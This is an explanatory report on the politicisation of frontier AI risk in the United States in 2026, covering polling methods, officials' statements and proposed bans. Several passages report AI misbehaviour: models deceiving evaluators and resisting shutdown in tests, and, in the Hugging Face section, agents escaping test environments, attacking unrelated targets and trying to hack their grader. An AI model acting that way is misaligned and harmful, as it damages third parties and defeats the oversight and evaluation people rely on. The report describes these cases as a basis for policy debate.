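# Politicisation of frontier AI: how officials' statements and proposed bans affect public views of AI risk

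## What it means for AI risk to become a partisan issue

The politicisation of frontier AI is the process by which American parties and elected officials have come to compete publicly over the most capable AI systems and the dangers they may bring. It became obvious in 2026, when the president and members of Congress took opposite positions on whether AI could end in catastrophe. Overall public concern appears steady. Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organisation, found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, the same share as in 2023. Over that period, however, Democrats replaced Republicans as the more worried party.

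It is hard to tell whether politicians contributed to that exchange, partly because "AI has become partisan" can mean several things. A poll that is relevant to one meaning may be irrelevant to the others.

### The technology and the people arguing over it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans at most intellectual tasks, though bills in Congress have their own definitions.

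The United States has two main parties, the Republicans on the right and the Democrats on the left. President Donald Trump, a Republican, opposes slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage, and in September 2026 he called warnings of AI catastrophe a "hoax". The same month, Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, proposed a bill to ban developing superintelligence. Congress makes federal law, and the fifty states make their own laws unless a federal rule prevents it, which is called preemption. A handful of companies build most frontier models, and their heads have also become political figures. By mid-September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all favoured pacing development, according to *Poll* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze.

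The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, summarises each side's arguments. Opponents of new rules say that AI lets small businesses operate at a scale once possible only for large firms, and that premature regulation would forfeit such gains and strengthen China's strategic position. Supporters answer that frontier models already deceive their evaluators and resist shutdown in controlled tests, and that the abilities now speeding up drug discovery also make it easier to carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons. They also cite more immediate harms, such as lost jobs and the demands of data centres.

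### Politicisation, polarisation, salience and policy disagreement

Politicisation concerns what politicians do. It may or may not be followed by polarisation, in which the opinions of the parties' supporters grow further apart. In *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017*, Chinn, Hart and Soroka (2020) measured the two separately in American newspapers. They found that politicians appeared more often over time and scientists less often, and that Democratic and Republican language grew apart.

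Data centres are a case of politicisation without polarisation. Candidates in both parties argued about them before the midterm elections of November 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) gives figures from two survey rounds on opposition to new data centres nearby. Between February–March and June–July, opposition rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The gap between the parties went from 18 points to 15, which is no real change given the sample sizes.

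Republicans and Democrats have moved apart in their views of OpenAI, but not of Anthropic, the company that quarrelled publicly with the president. Anthropic infuriated the Trump administration in 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Yet Anthropic's reputation score differed by only one point between Republicans and Democrats in the poll that Axios (2026) runs with Harris. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and twelve points higher in 2026.

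Supporters of different parties can also disagree about AI risk before the parties have said much about it. In May 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 and 60% of those who had voted for Joe Biden thought that AI threatened humanity, according to the Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*. A single poll can't show whether that gap was growing. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, who found that people's beliefs about whom AI will enrich and whom it will replace already line up with their politics. The researchers think politicians could easily exploit this division.

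Salience is how much an issue weighs with people when they rank their concerns or vote. It can be low even where fear is high. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Measured salience also depends on how the question is asked. When voters rated sixteen issues one by one in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. Respondents to that survey could call any number of issues very important, while those in the first could name only two. Salience can also differ by party while staying modest overall. In the Pew survey, 54% of those backing Democratic candidates called AI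 very important, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans.

People can also share a fear of AI while disagreeing about policy. A Politico poll of September 2026 is usually cited to illustrate this. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split over whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries. In The Blaze's breakdown by 2024 vote, 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while 44% on the right and 58% on the left wanted a pause. The contrast between agreement on the danger and disagreement on the remedy is weaker than these figures suggest, because adding those who saw a "significant" or "moderate" risk brings the totals to 61% on the right and 72% on the left. That is an 11-point difference in belief, compared with a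 14-point difference over the pause.

Policy disagreement does not have to follow party lines. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. Seventeen Republican governors publicly opposed the moratorium, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*).

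In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021–22, only about 2% of those they contacted, and traced the passage of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They propose that four things can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who joins the debate, and which existing policy area the issue falls under. For example, a bill about an algorithm can pass with little dispute if it is treated as insurance pricing but divide legislators if it is treated as policing. In the early years, legislators also had few party cues, which are signals of where a party or its leader stands that a person may rely on instead of studying the issue.

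### What a poll about AI is measuring

Pew's question about concern and excitement measures general unease. It doesn't specify a danger, so a respondent may be thinking about schoolwork or human extinction.

People can believe that AI poses specific risks, such as lost jobs, hacking, loss of control (AI systems that people can no longer correct or switch off) or extinction, without viewing it negatively overall. In Annenberg's summer round, 69% of respondents expected AI to harm personal privacy over the next ten years and 58% expected it to harm employment, but only 39% thought its overall effect on the country would be negative.

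Support for rules is also different, and poll questions about it vary in how specific they are. 68% told Annenberg that the government has done too little. *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, describes an AI Policy Institute poll in which 68% also supported a specific proposal, a formal review of the most advanced models before release. Someone can agree that the government has done too little and still dislike that proposal.

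People who are equally worried about AI can still differ in how much they trust whoever makes the rules. In 2025, when the two parties' supporters were about equally concerned, Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% and 54%. These differences seem to reflect attitudes to governments more than to AI. In May 2023, with Biden in office, 59% of Republicans told Fox News that they were not confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. By February 2026, with Trump in office, Democrats had become the more sceptical party (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). A Democrat can want strict rules and distrust the administration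 that would write them without being inconsistent, though separate polls on the two questions could easily make these views look contradictory.

### Calculating a partisan gap

The partisan gap is the percentage of one party's supporters who give a particular answer minus the percentage of the other party's supporters who do. In an invented example, 60% of Republicans and 48% of Democrats say that AI worries them, so the gap (Republican minus Democratic) is +12 points. Three years later the shares are 50% and 58%, and the gap is −8, a swing of 20 points. If the parties are the same size and there are no other voters, the national figure is 54% both times, so it can stay flat while the parties' views move in opposite directions.

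Gaps are also less certain than the shares that go into them. In the May 2026 poll by AP-NORC (2026), a partnership of the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, the margin of error was 5.9 points for Republicans and 5.8 for Democrats. For two independent groups, the margin on the difference is the square root of the summed squares:

√(5.9² + 5.8²) ≈ 8.3 points

A poll of that size could not distinguish the invented gap of −8 from no gap. The margin of error on the change in the gap from one such poll to the next is nearly 12 points. The invented 20-point swing would exceed that margin, but many shifts that make headlines would not.

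Question wording also affects poll results. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful AI development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 chose careful development. Politico's question presented falling behind as a possible consequence of caution, and opinion split. Polls also differ on which party people prefer on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican edge in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. Different questions and samples are a likelier explanation than a change in public opinion within a week.

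Who counts as a Republican or Democrat also matters. In Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)* (2026), 28% of adults call themselves Republicans and 29% call themselves Democrats. Another 15% are independents who say they lean Republican, and 19% are independents who say they lean Democratic. Pew counts these "leaners" with the party they lean towards because their views resemble those of its members, and they make up more than a third of each side. Other pollsters sort people by their last presidential vote, which leaves out everyone who did not vote.

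Independents also change which party they lean toward. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) shows Republican leaners falling by three points between 2024 and 2025 and Democratic leaners rising by three. If people worried about AI switch from the Republican side to the Democratic side, worry falls among Republicans, rises among Democrats and stays level nationally, even if nobody changes their mind about AI. Such switching probably explains only a little of the pattern in Pew's data, where the Republican side, including leaners, shrank from 45% of adults in 2023 to 43% in 2026. Even if everyone who left had been worried about AI, the share of Republicans who were worried would have dropped by only about two points. But more people may have switched in both directions than the net totals show, and that could explain more of the pattern.

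Party and ideology overlap only partly. Gallup finds that 77% of Republicans call themselves conservative and 59% of Democrats call themselves liberal. The exchange of positions that Pew found took place mainly among conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats, while the views of moderates in both parties hardly changed. Eichen and colleagues found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, a 12-point gap, but party had no significant effect once they accounted for ideology, age, race and other traits. The gap still exists, but this result suggests that people's general outlook, or something else associated with party, may be producing it.

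### Kinds of evidence

In theory, an official's statement could change voters' minds because they follow a cue from their own party or recoil from an out-party cue, which comes from the side they oppose. The precedent scholars know best is climate change, which can show that this has happened before but not that AI is going the same way.

Repeating the same survey question with new samples over the years shows whether the views of the parties' supporters have diverged, but not why.

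Before-and-after comparisons show whether opinion shifted around the date of a particular statement. The best of them interview the same people each time, which avoids the problem of people who lean towards a party being counted in a different group from one survey to the next. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 rounds. The estimated rise in opposition to data centres was 11.8 points, give or take about 5, across the full samples and 12.5 points, give or take about 3.5, among the people interviewed twice. But comparing dates cannot separate the effect of a presidential post from the effects of other events in the same weeks.

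Only randomised experiments can isolate the effect of a message on what people say. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts and compare their answers, so any difference beyond chance comes from the text. Some of these experiments test framing, which means emphasising certain considerations, such as jobs, China or extinction. Others attach a party's or a politician's name to the argument. The more trustworthy ones are preregistered, meaning the researchers publicly fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. These experiments measure only whether reading a message changes people's answers just afterwards. Outside the experiment, many people would never have seen the message, or would have seen it alongside a rebuttal.

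## What officials and public figures have said about AI risk

Until the summer of 2026, American politicians argued about AI mainly in terms of jobs, children's safety, electricity bills and which level of government should write the rules. The possibility that AI could kill everyone became a subject of ordinary party politics within about two weeks in September.

### Before the summer of 2026

President Joe Biden, a Democrat, issued an order on AI oversight in 2023, and his administration asked Congress to develop its own policies, with little result. A bipartisan Senate working group recommended in 2024 that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but there was hardly any follow-up, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*. Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after he returned to office.

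Trump's support for the industry already had critics on the right. In November 2025 Steve Bannon, Tucker Carlson and Laura Loomer, all prominent in Trump's movement, said his support would cost Republicans the 2026 election (Good Morning America, *Inside MAGA's growing fight to stop Trump's AI revolution*, 2025). A month later Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed an "AI bill of rights" covering data privacy, parental controls and the use of a person's name or likeness.

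In early 2026 the main dispute was over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. Trump and his AI adviser David Sacks called the state laws a burden on innovation, while state lawmakers, including some Republicans, defended the laws they had passed in the absence of federal ones (Michigan Public, *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman from Florida who seldom disagrees with Trump, thought his state could regulate AI sensibly and doubted that Congress could. He guessed that Trump was mostly worried about California (Washington Examiner, *Byron Donalds voices rare disagreement with Trump on AI policy*).

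Democrats talked about economics. Senator Mark Kelly wanted to tax AI companies' profits to retrain people who lose their jobs to automation, and Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez warned of growing inequality. Democratic Representative Sara Jacobs told the Daily Herald that neither party's coalition had a uniform view of technology.

In June, Trump was closer to Sanders than to many Republican senators on public ownership of AI companies. He proposed that the federal government take shares in the largest ones. At least a dozen Republican offices in Congress opposed the idea, including those of Senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley, according to NOTUS's *Senate Republicans Break With Trump On His AI Equity Idea*. Sanders also wanted public stakes, but his version would collect the shares through a tax (Fortune, 2026).

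### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Months before the argument about extinction, the administration had targeted Anthropic for refusing to lift its safeguards. The Pentagon tried to label the company a security risk, and the government temporarily banned one of its more advanced models, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

The dispute was about who decides how the armed forces may use a commercial product, and people could take a side without having a view on runaway AI. Some Democrats had separate worries about military use. At a House roundtable, Representative Yassamin Ansari raised concerns about how the administration was using AI in its war with Iran, according to Representative Min's office.

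Trump returned to the quarrel in September, writing that his administration had stopped Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and that Amodei was now posing as a "perfect little angel". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI danger is a hoax, since it credits the government with preventing some harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reported that the Defense Department joined in with a graphic promoting "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety research.

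### The break-in at Hugging Face

Outlook India, citing OpenAI's disclosure, reported that in July 2026 experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environments, reached the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers store code. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in August.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), a competitor, gave the fullest interpretation by a public figure. He wrote that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored their performance. He acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he was alarmed by what more capable models could do if they behaved the same way. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole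 internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That figure is his extrapolation, and it depends on capabilities continuing to grow at the pace he described. He added that less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened an investigation into OpenAI in the second week of September. He treated the matter as a product safety issue. At a hearing on 30 September, he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, but that a company should pay when a recklessly designed agent crashes a hospital's systems or shuts down a bank (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). His position shows that politicians can react strongly to the incident without accepting the prediction Amodei drew from it.

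### 7 to 13 September: the call to slow down

In the week of 7 September, Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, left Anthropic and wrote that AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade. The Hindustan Times' *'Will be bigger than internet'* reported that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The message went viral. According to Talking Points Memo's *Trump and His Adviser Describe Criticism of AI as a Shadowy Plot*, Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told Fox that it was a "well-orchestrated media op" meant to frighten people into accepting a government takeover of AI.

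Senior Democrats also spoke before the companies' leaders did. On the 10th, former president Barack Obama told a party fundraiser that Democrats needed a framework for public discussion of a technology moving very fast in private hands. He said that if he were running for president, he would have a clear plan covering safety, children and lost jobs. On the 11th, Hillary Clinton, the party's 2016 presidential candidate, called for an AI commission and an effort to enlist China.

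Amodei published his essay on Saturday the 12th. He gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident, and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. His plan has three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others.
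2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

He did not propose to stop training models. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that an extra year or two now would let researchers study models they could learn more from.

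Sam Altman agreed, promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, and said the company would delay selling shares to the public until 2027 because of safety concerns. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead delay releasing new capabilities (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Musk's version differs considerably from Amodei's because it would not change how fast capabilities improve, which Amodei wanted to slow even inside the companies.

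The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, spoke with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, about legislation they were working on. Thune thought Congress could guard against the most serious threats without harming the country's position in the AI race.

In Ireland on Sunday the 13th, Trump called the people raising the alarm about AI "negative forces". House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium was impossible because China would overtake the United States, though he also wanted companies to make sure their models were safe. At a rally in Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat seeking re-election, complained of "the crushing weakness of our politics" when the stakes were so high.

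### 14 September: the "hoax" posts

Trump wrote six posts about AI that Monday on Truth Social, his social media platform. He began one by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He went on to call "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax, like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. Stan (2026) links to the original post in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*.

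In other posts he compared the warnings to those about climate change, blamed Democrats for them, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He predicted that AI and data centres would drive more growth than oil or the internet. He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China.

Trump claimed that China's president, Xi Jinping, had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. Chinese officials' statements were more mixed. The Los Angeles Times reported that on the same day, the country's spy chief warned that AI could endanger the Communist Party's hold on power, while the foreign ministry complained about "fearmongering".

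Trump continued the campaign by telephone, calling Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speaker. The two agreed that there was too much alarmism, and Trump assured the audience that robots would not take over. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, argues that Trump had favoured rapid AI development from the start but came to take opposition to it more personally, seeing the boom as his own achievement and the warnings as an attempt to take it from him.

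Voters who followed the news that Monday would also have seen reports of falling share prices, which Outlook India attributed partly to anxiety about AI, and of a new code of conduct in which Microsoft declared that AI must remain under human control.

### 15 to 19 September: the gloss and the "AI Force"

Johnson explained the president's word to reporters on Tuesday the 15th, saying that Trump was denying only that everyone would be dead within a decade. He also suggested that the media had whipped up a catastrophe seven weeks before an election. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* gives his remarks at length. His reading is much narrower than Trump's post, which covered takeover, destruction and "all other things bad". Many people who worry about AI would agree that humanity will probably survive the next ten years.

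Vice President JD Vance instead compared the predictions to a "Trojan horse" for regulations that would hurt the country. House Democrats met privately that day to discuss AI, and Sanders invited senators to a briefing with experts on the 16th. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill to evaluate advanced systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On the 17th Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, called for the government to nationalise AI.

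On Saturday the 19th Trump promised an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force, and an "AI czar" to oversee the technology. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* that the czar's post had been vacant since March and that creating the Space Force took an act of Congress. Trump also repeated his claim that the "Radical Left Dumocrats" had generated the hoax, starting with an attack on data centres. Yet in a New York Times/Siena poll from that week, 47% of Republicans also opposed building data centres to power AI. In another post, Trump invited his followers to vote on a new name for artificial intelligence.

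### 22 September: the United Nations

Trump told the UN General Assembly that federal documents would now call AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. Researchers use the term differently, as Financial Express' *Trump's UN Speech* noted. If the new usage catches on, voters who hear of a ban on superintelligence, such as the one in Sanders's bill, could reasonably take it for a ban on AI.

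Parts of the speech were milder than the posts. Trump repeated that the safety warnings were a hoax and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, promising to "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). But he also said that "we have to be careful" and that law enforcement would rein in the sector if needed, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). His position seems to be that the executive can use its existing powers to deal with misconduct by companies, and that new rules are unnecessary.

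He also said that the people now warning about AI had once claimed that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. He was apparently referring to a 2018 UN report, which put the world about 12 years from a warming threshold and did not predict that everyone would die (Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*).

Less than an hour earlier, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for "responsible pacing" and independent oversight. He compared the task to managing nuclear weapons during the Cold War, when rival powers set up ways to avoid misunderstandings. He saw the danger as "technology without accountability" rather than technology itself, ITWeb's *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* reported. A UN scientific panel had just described a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm.

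Other leaders were concerned about both safety and being left behind. Emmanuel Macron of France wanted public capacity to audit AI models and wanted France to compete in building them. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil attacked a handful of technology companies for racing without ethical limits. Before the session, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for mandatory safeguards on advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China supported the call (UNN's *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI*).

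Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told AP that Trump had treated AI as a non-issue and Guterres had treated it as science fiction. He said both encouraged people to pick a team instead of asking which controls would work. This seems a little harsh on Guterres, who did propose shared testing and a risk management framework, though "killer robots" made the headlines.

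### The companies' motives and the race with China

Trump and Rahm Emanuel both noted that AI companies were asking for regulation, which industries rarely do, but drew opposite conclusions. Trump found the request suspicious. Emanuel, Obama's former chief of staff and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, said that he had never before known an industry or chief executive to ask for oversight, and that Washington was "pushing an open door". Clinton also cited the companies' own statements, saying that their leaders were in effect asking the government to stop them before something terrible happened.

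Sacks wrote that if the companies' unreleased models are frightening, they can slow down without anyone's permission. He suspected that they wanted regulation to include an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they could form a cartel. He also thought they wanted a federal approval process to replace their liability for damage. The first suspicion has some basis, because the second step of Amodei's plan is for competitors to agree on limits, which he concedes is legally difficult.

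People who want much stricter rules share some of this distrust. Hawley also opposes an antitrust exemption and any role for the companies in writing the rules, but he wants Congress to make them liable for what their agents do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when it called for a slower one, and argues that regulators rather than Amodei should set the pace. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, says that the public can't trust the industry to regulate itself but should believe it about the danger. (Truthout describes the companies as preferring self-regulation to government oversight. That is wrong about Amodei, who asked governments to make outside evaluation compulsory.)

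Trump has interests of his own. He launched Stargate, a $500 billion AI investment venture, days into his second term, and his financial disclosures for 2026 show he spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Interests on either side are a reason to look for other evidence, but they don't show whether the danger is real. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence than the chief executives' opinions because it was an actual event that people outside OpenAI could investigate.

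The argument that competition with China rules out a slowdown doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Trump believes that the United States leads "by a lot" and that whoever wins AI wins outright, so any slowdown would give away a decisive advantage. Amodei replied that a coordinated slowdown could preserve the American lead. Altman went further and said that competitive pressure could not justify recklessness, but he wanted the government's help with international coordination. Much therefore depends on whether the United States and China could reach an agreement that each could verify, which Amodei concedes would be hard.

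### Dissent within the parties

Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reported on 18 September that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers had told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously. Senator Thom Tillis said that the danger was "not a hoax" and pointed to what Anthropic and others had seen. Senator John Kennedy feared that AI systems could become something like an independent species that no longer worked for people, and he planned to propose requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. Senator Kevin Cramer focused on public opinion, calling Trump's stance "the least popular position in America".

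Cruz, who had earlier favoured a federal ban on state AI rules, called the warnings "scary as hell" and asked for much more regulation. The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of '28* suggests he may be preparing to run against Vance for the next presidential nomination. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, said data centre companies had dug their own grave.

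A dozen or so lawmakers is still a small part of a congressional party with more than 250 members, and those who spoke to MS NOW were not a random sample. Other Republicans dismissed the apocalyptic warnings as a money grab, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). At Hawley's hearing, Senator Joni Ernst acknowledged concerns but stressed AI's potential uses. By 2 October, Politico was describing a split in the party over Hawley's campaign, according to a summary in Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026).

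Republican donors worried about the midterms but disagreed about how much AI mattered. One anonymously told Politico, "While AI may not kill us all, it might kill vulnerable Republicans this year," according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue*. Another thought voters cared little about AI apart from data centres, and blamed diesel prices and the war in Iran for the party's troubles.

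Democrats differed mainly over how far to go. Obama wanted a plan, Clinton wanted a commission and "sensible" regulation, and Representative Don Beyer wanted bipartisan bills that he thought could already pass. These proposals were much more modest than Sanders's ban. Some of the overlap with Sanders came from the right. At a Washington conference on the 15th, Bannon, who called the moment "a hinge in history", expressed views that overlapped with Sanders's.

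### Four kinds of statement

The statements fall roughly into four kinds, and one speaker can make several of them at once.

| Kind | Republicans and the administration | Democrats and allies | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of risk | Trump; Johnson, about extinction within ten years | None of those quoted above | Huang, who called the risks overblown |
| Warning | Tillis, John Kennedy, Cruz, Bannon | Obama, Clinton | Amodei, Altman, Coxon, Guterres |
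| Blame of the other party | Trump, on Democrats | Clinton, on Trump's conduct in office | None of those quoted above |
| Attack on a company or its motives | Trump and Sacks, on those asking for regulation; Hawley, on OpenAI | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, on the industry's economic power | Karpf, Greer, Lula |

Trump's posts of 14 September belong in the denial, blame and attack rows. Some positions fit none of the rows well. Johnson accepts that safety matters but argues against a moratorium because of the consequences of losing to China. Hawley wants strict liability but takes no view on extinction.

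Republican and Democratic supporters therefore heard different messages about AI risk. The president denied the danger, while several Republican senators affirmed it. Prominent figures on the Democratic side treated the danger as real but disagreed about the remedy. Supporters of both parties also heard attacks on AI companies, often from people who disagreed on most other issues.

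## The bans, regulations and incentives that officials have proposed

By late November 2026, Congress had not passed any of the major bills on frontier AI. The government's strongest action against a frontier model came in June, when the Trump administration used existing powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The pending bills range from a permanent ban backed by prison terms to prizes for research, and several have sponsors from both parties.

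### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced this bill on 23 September 2026. Some outlets, including MeriTalk in *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, give the date as 3 September, but on that day the two lawmakers only announced the bill and published a summary. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called it "forthcoming legislation". Their 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says they introduced it "today".

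The bill would ban any system that meets either of its two definitions of artificial superintelligence. As Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the first covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The ban would apply to building, deploying, acquiring and distributing such systems, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It has no expiry date, though a later Congress could repeal it.

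Another clause bans AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

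The temporary pause, which is separate from the ban, would start at once and stop work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems that take 10^25 or more computing operations to train. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend heavily on the president. A president who wanted a long pause could leave posts in the department empty, while Trump, who would presumably want no pause, could fill them quickly and write weak rules.

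The department would have cabinet rank, and a board of scientists would advise it. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

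The maximum 20-year prison term applies to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, who recklessly violate the law. The sponsors compare it to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could forfeit intellectual property and other assets, or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which would force it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

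Sanders argues that restrictions should be compulsory because the companies' own leaders admit they are losing control, so letting them build more advanced products would be irresponsible. Casar added that no other industry sets its own safety limits based on how much risk it is willing to tolerate. Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that nobody should gamble on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

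The main objection is that a pause in one country would let others catch up. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry had raised this concern. The bill partly addresses it by directing the new department and the State Department to seek international agreements and by making export controls part of the effort, but the American pause would begin before any other country had agreed to anything. Some people who share Sanders's fears also think he goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

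### Whether the ban would reach current models

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. The summary they published on 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. In the 23 September release, a system has to exceed human performance across most domains.

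The change from matching to exceeding narrows the definition. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that equals human reasoning. A model at that level could have been illegal under the first wording, but under the second it would fall outside this part of the definition unless it also surpassed people in most domains.

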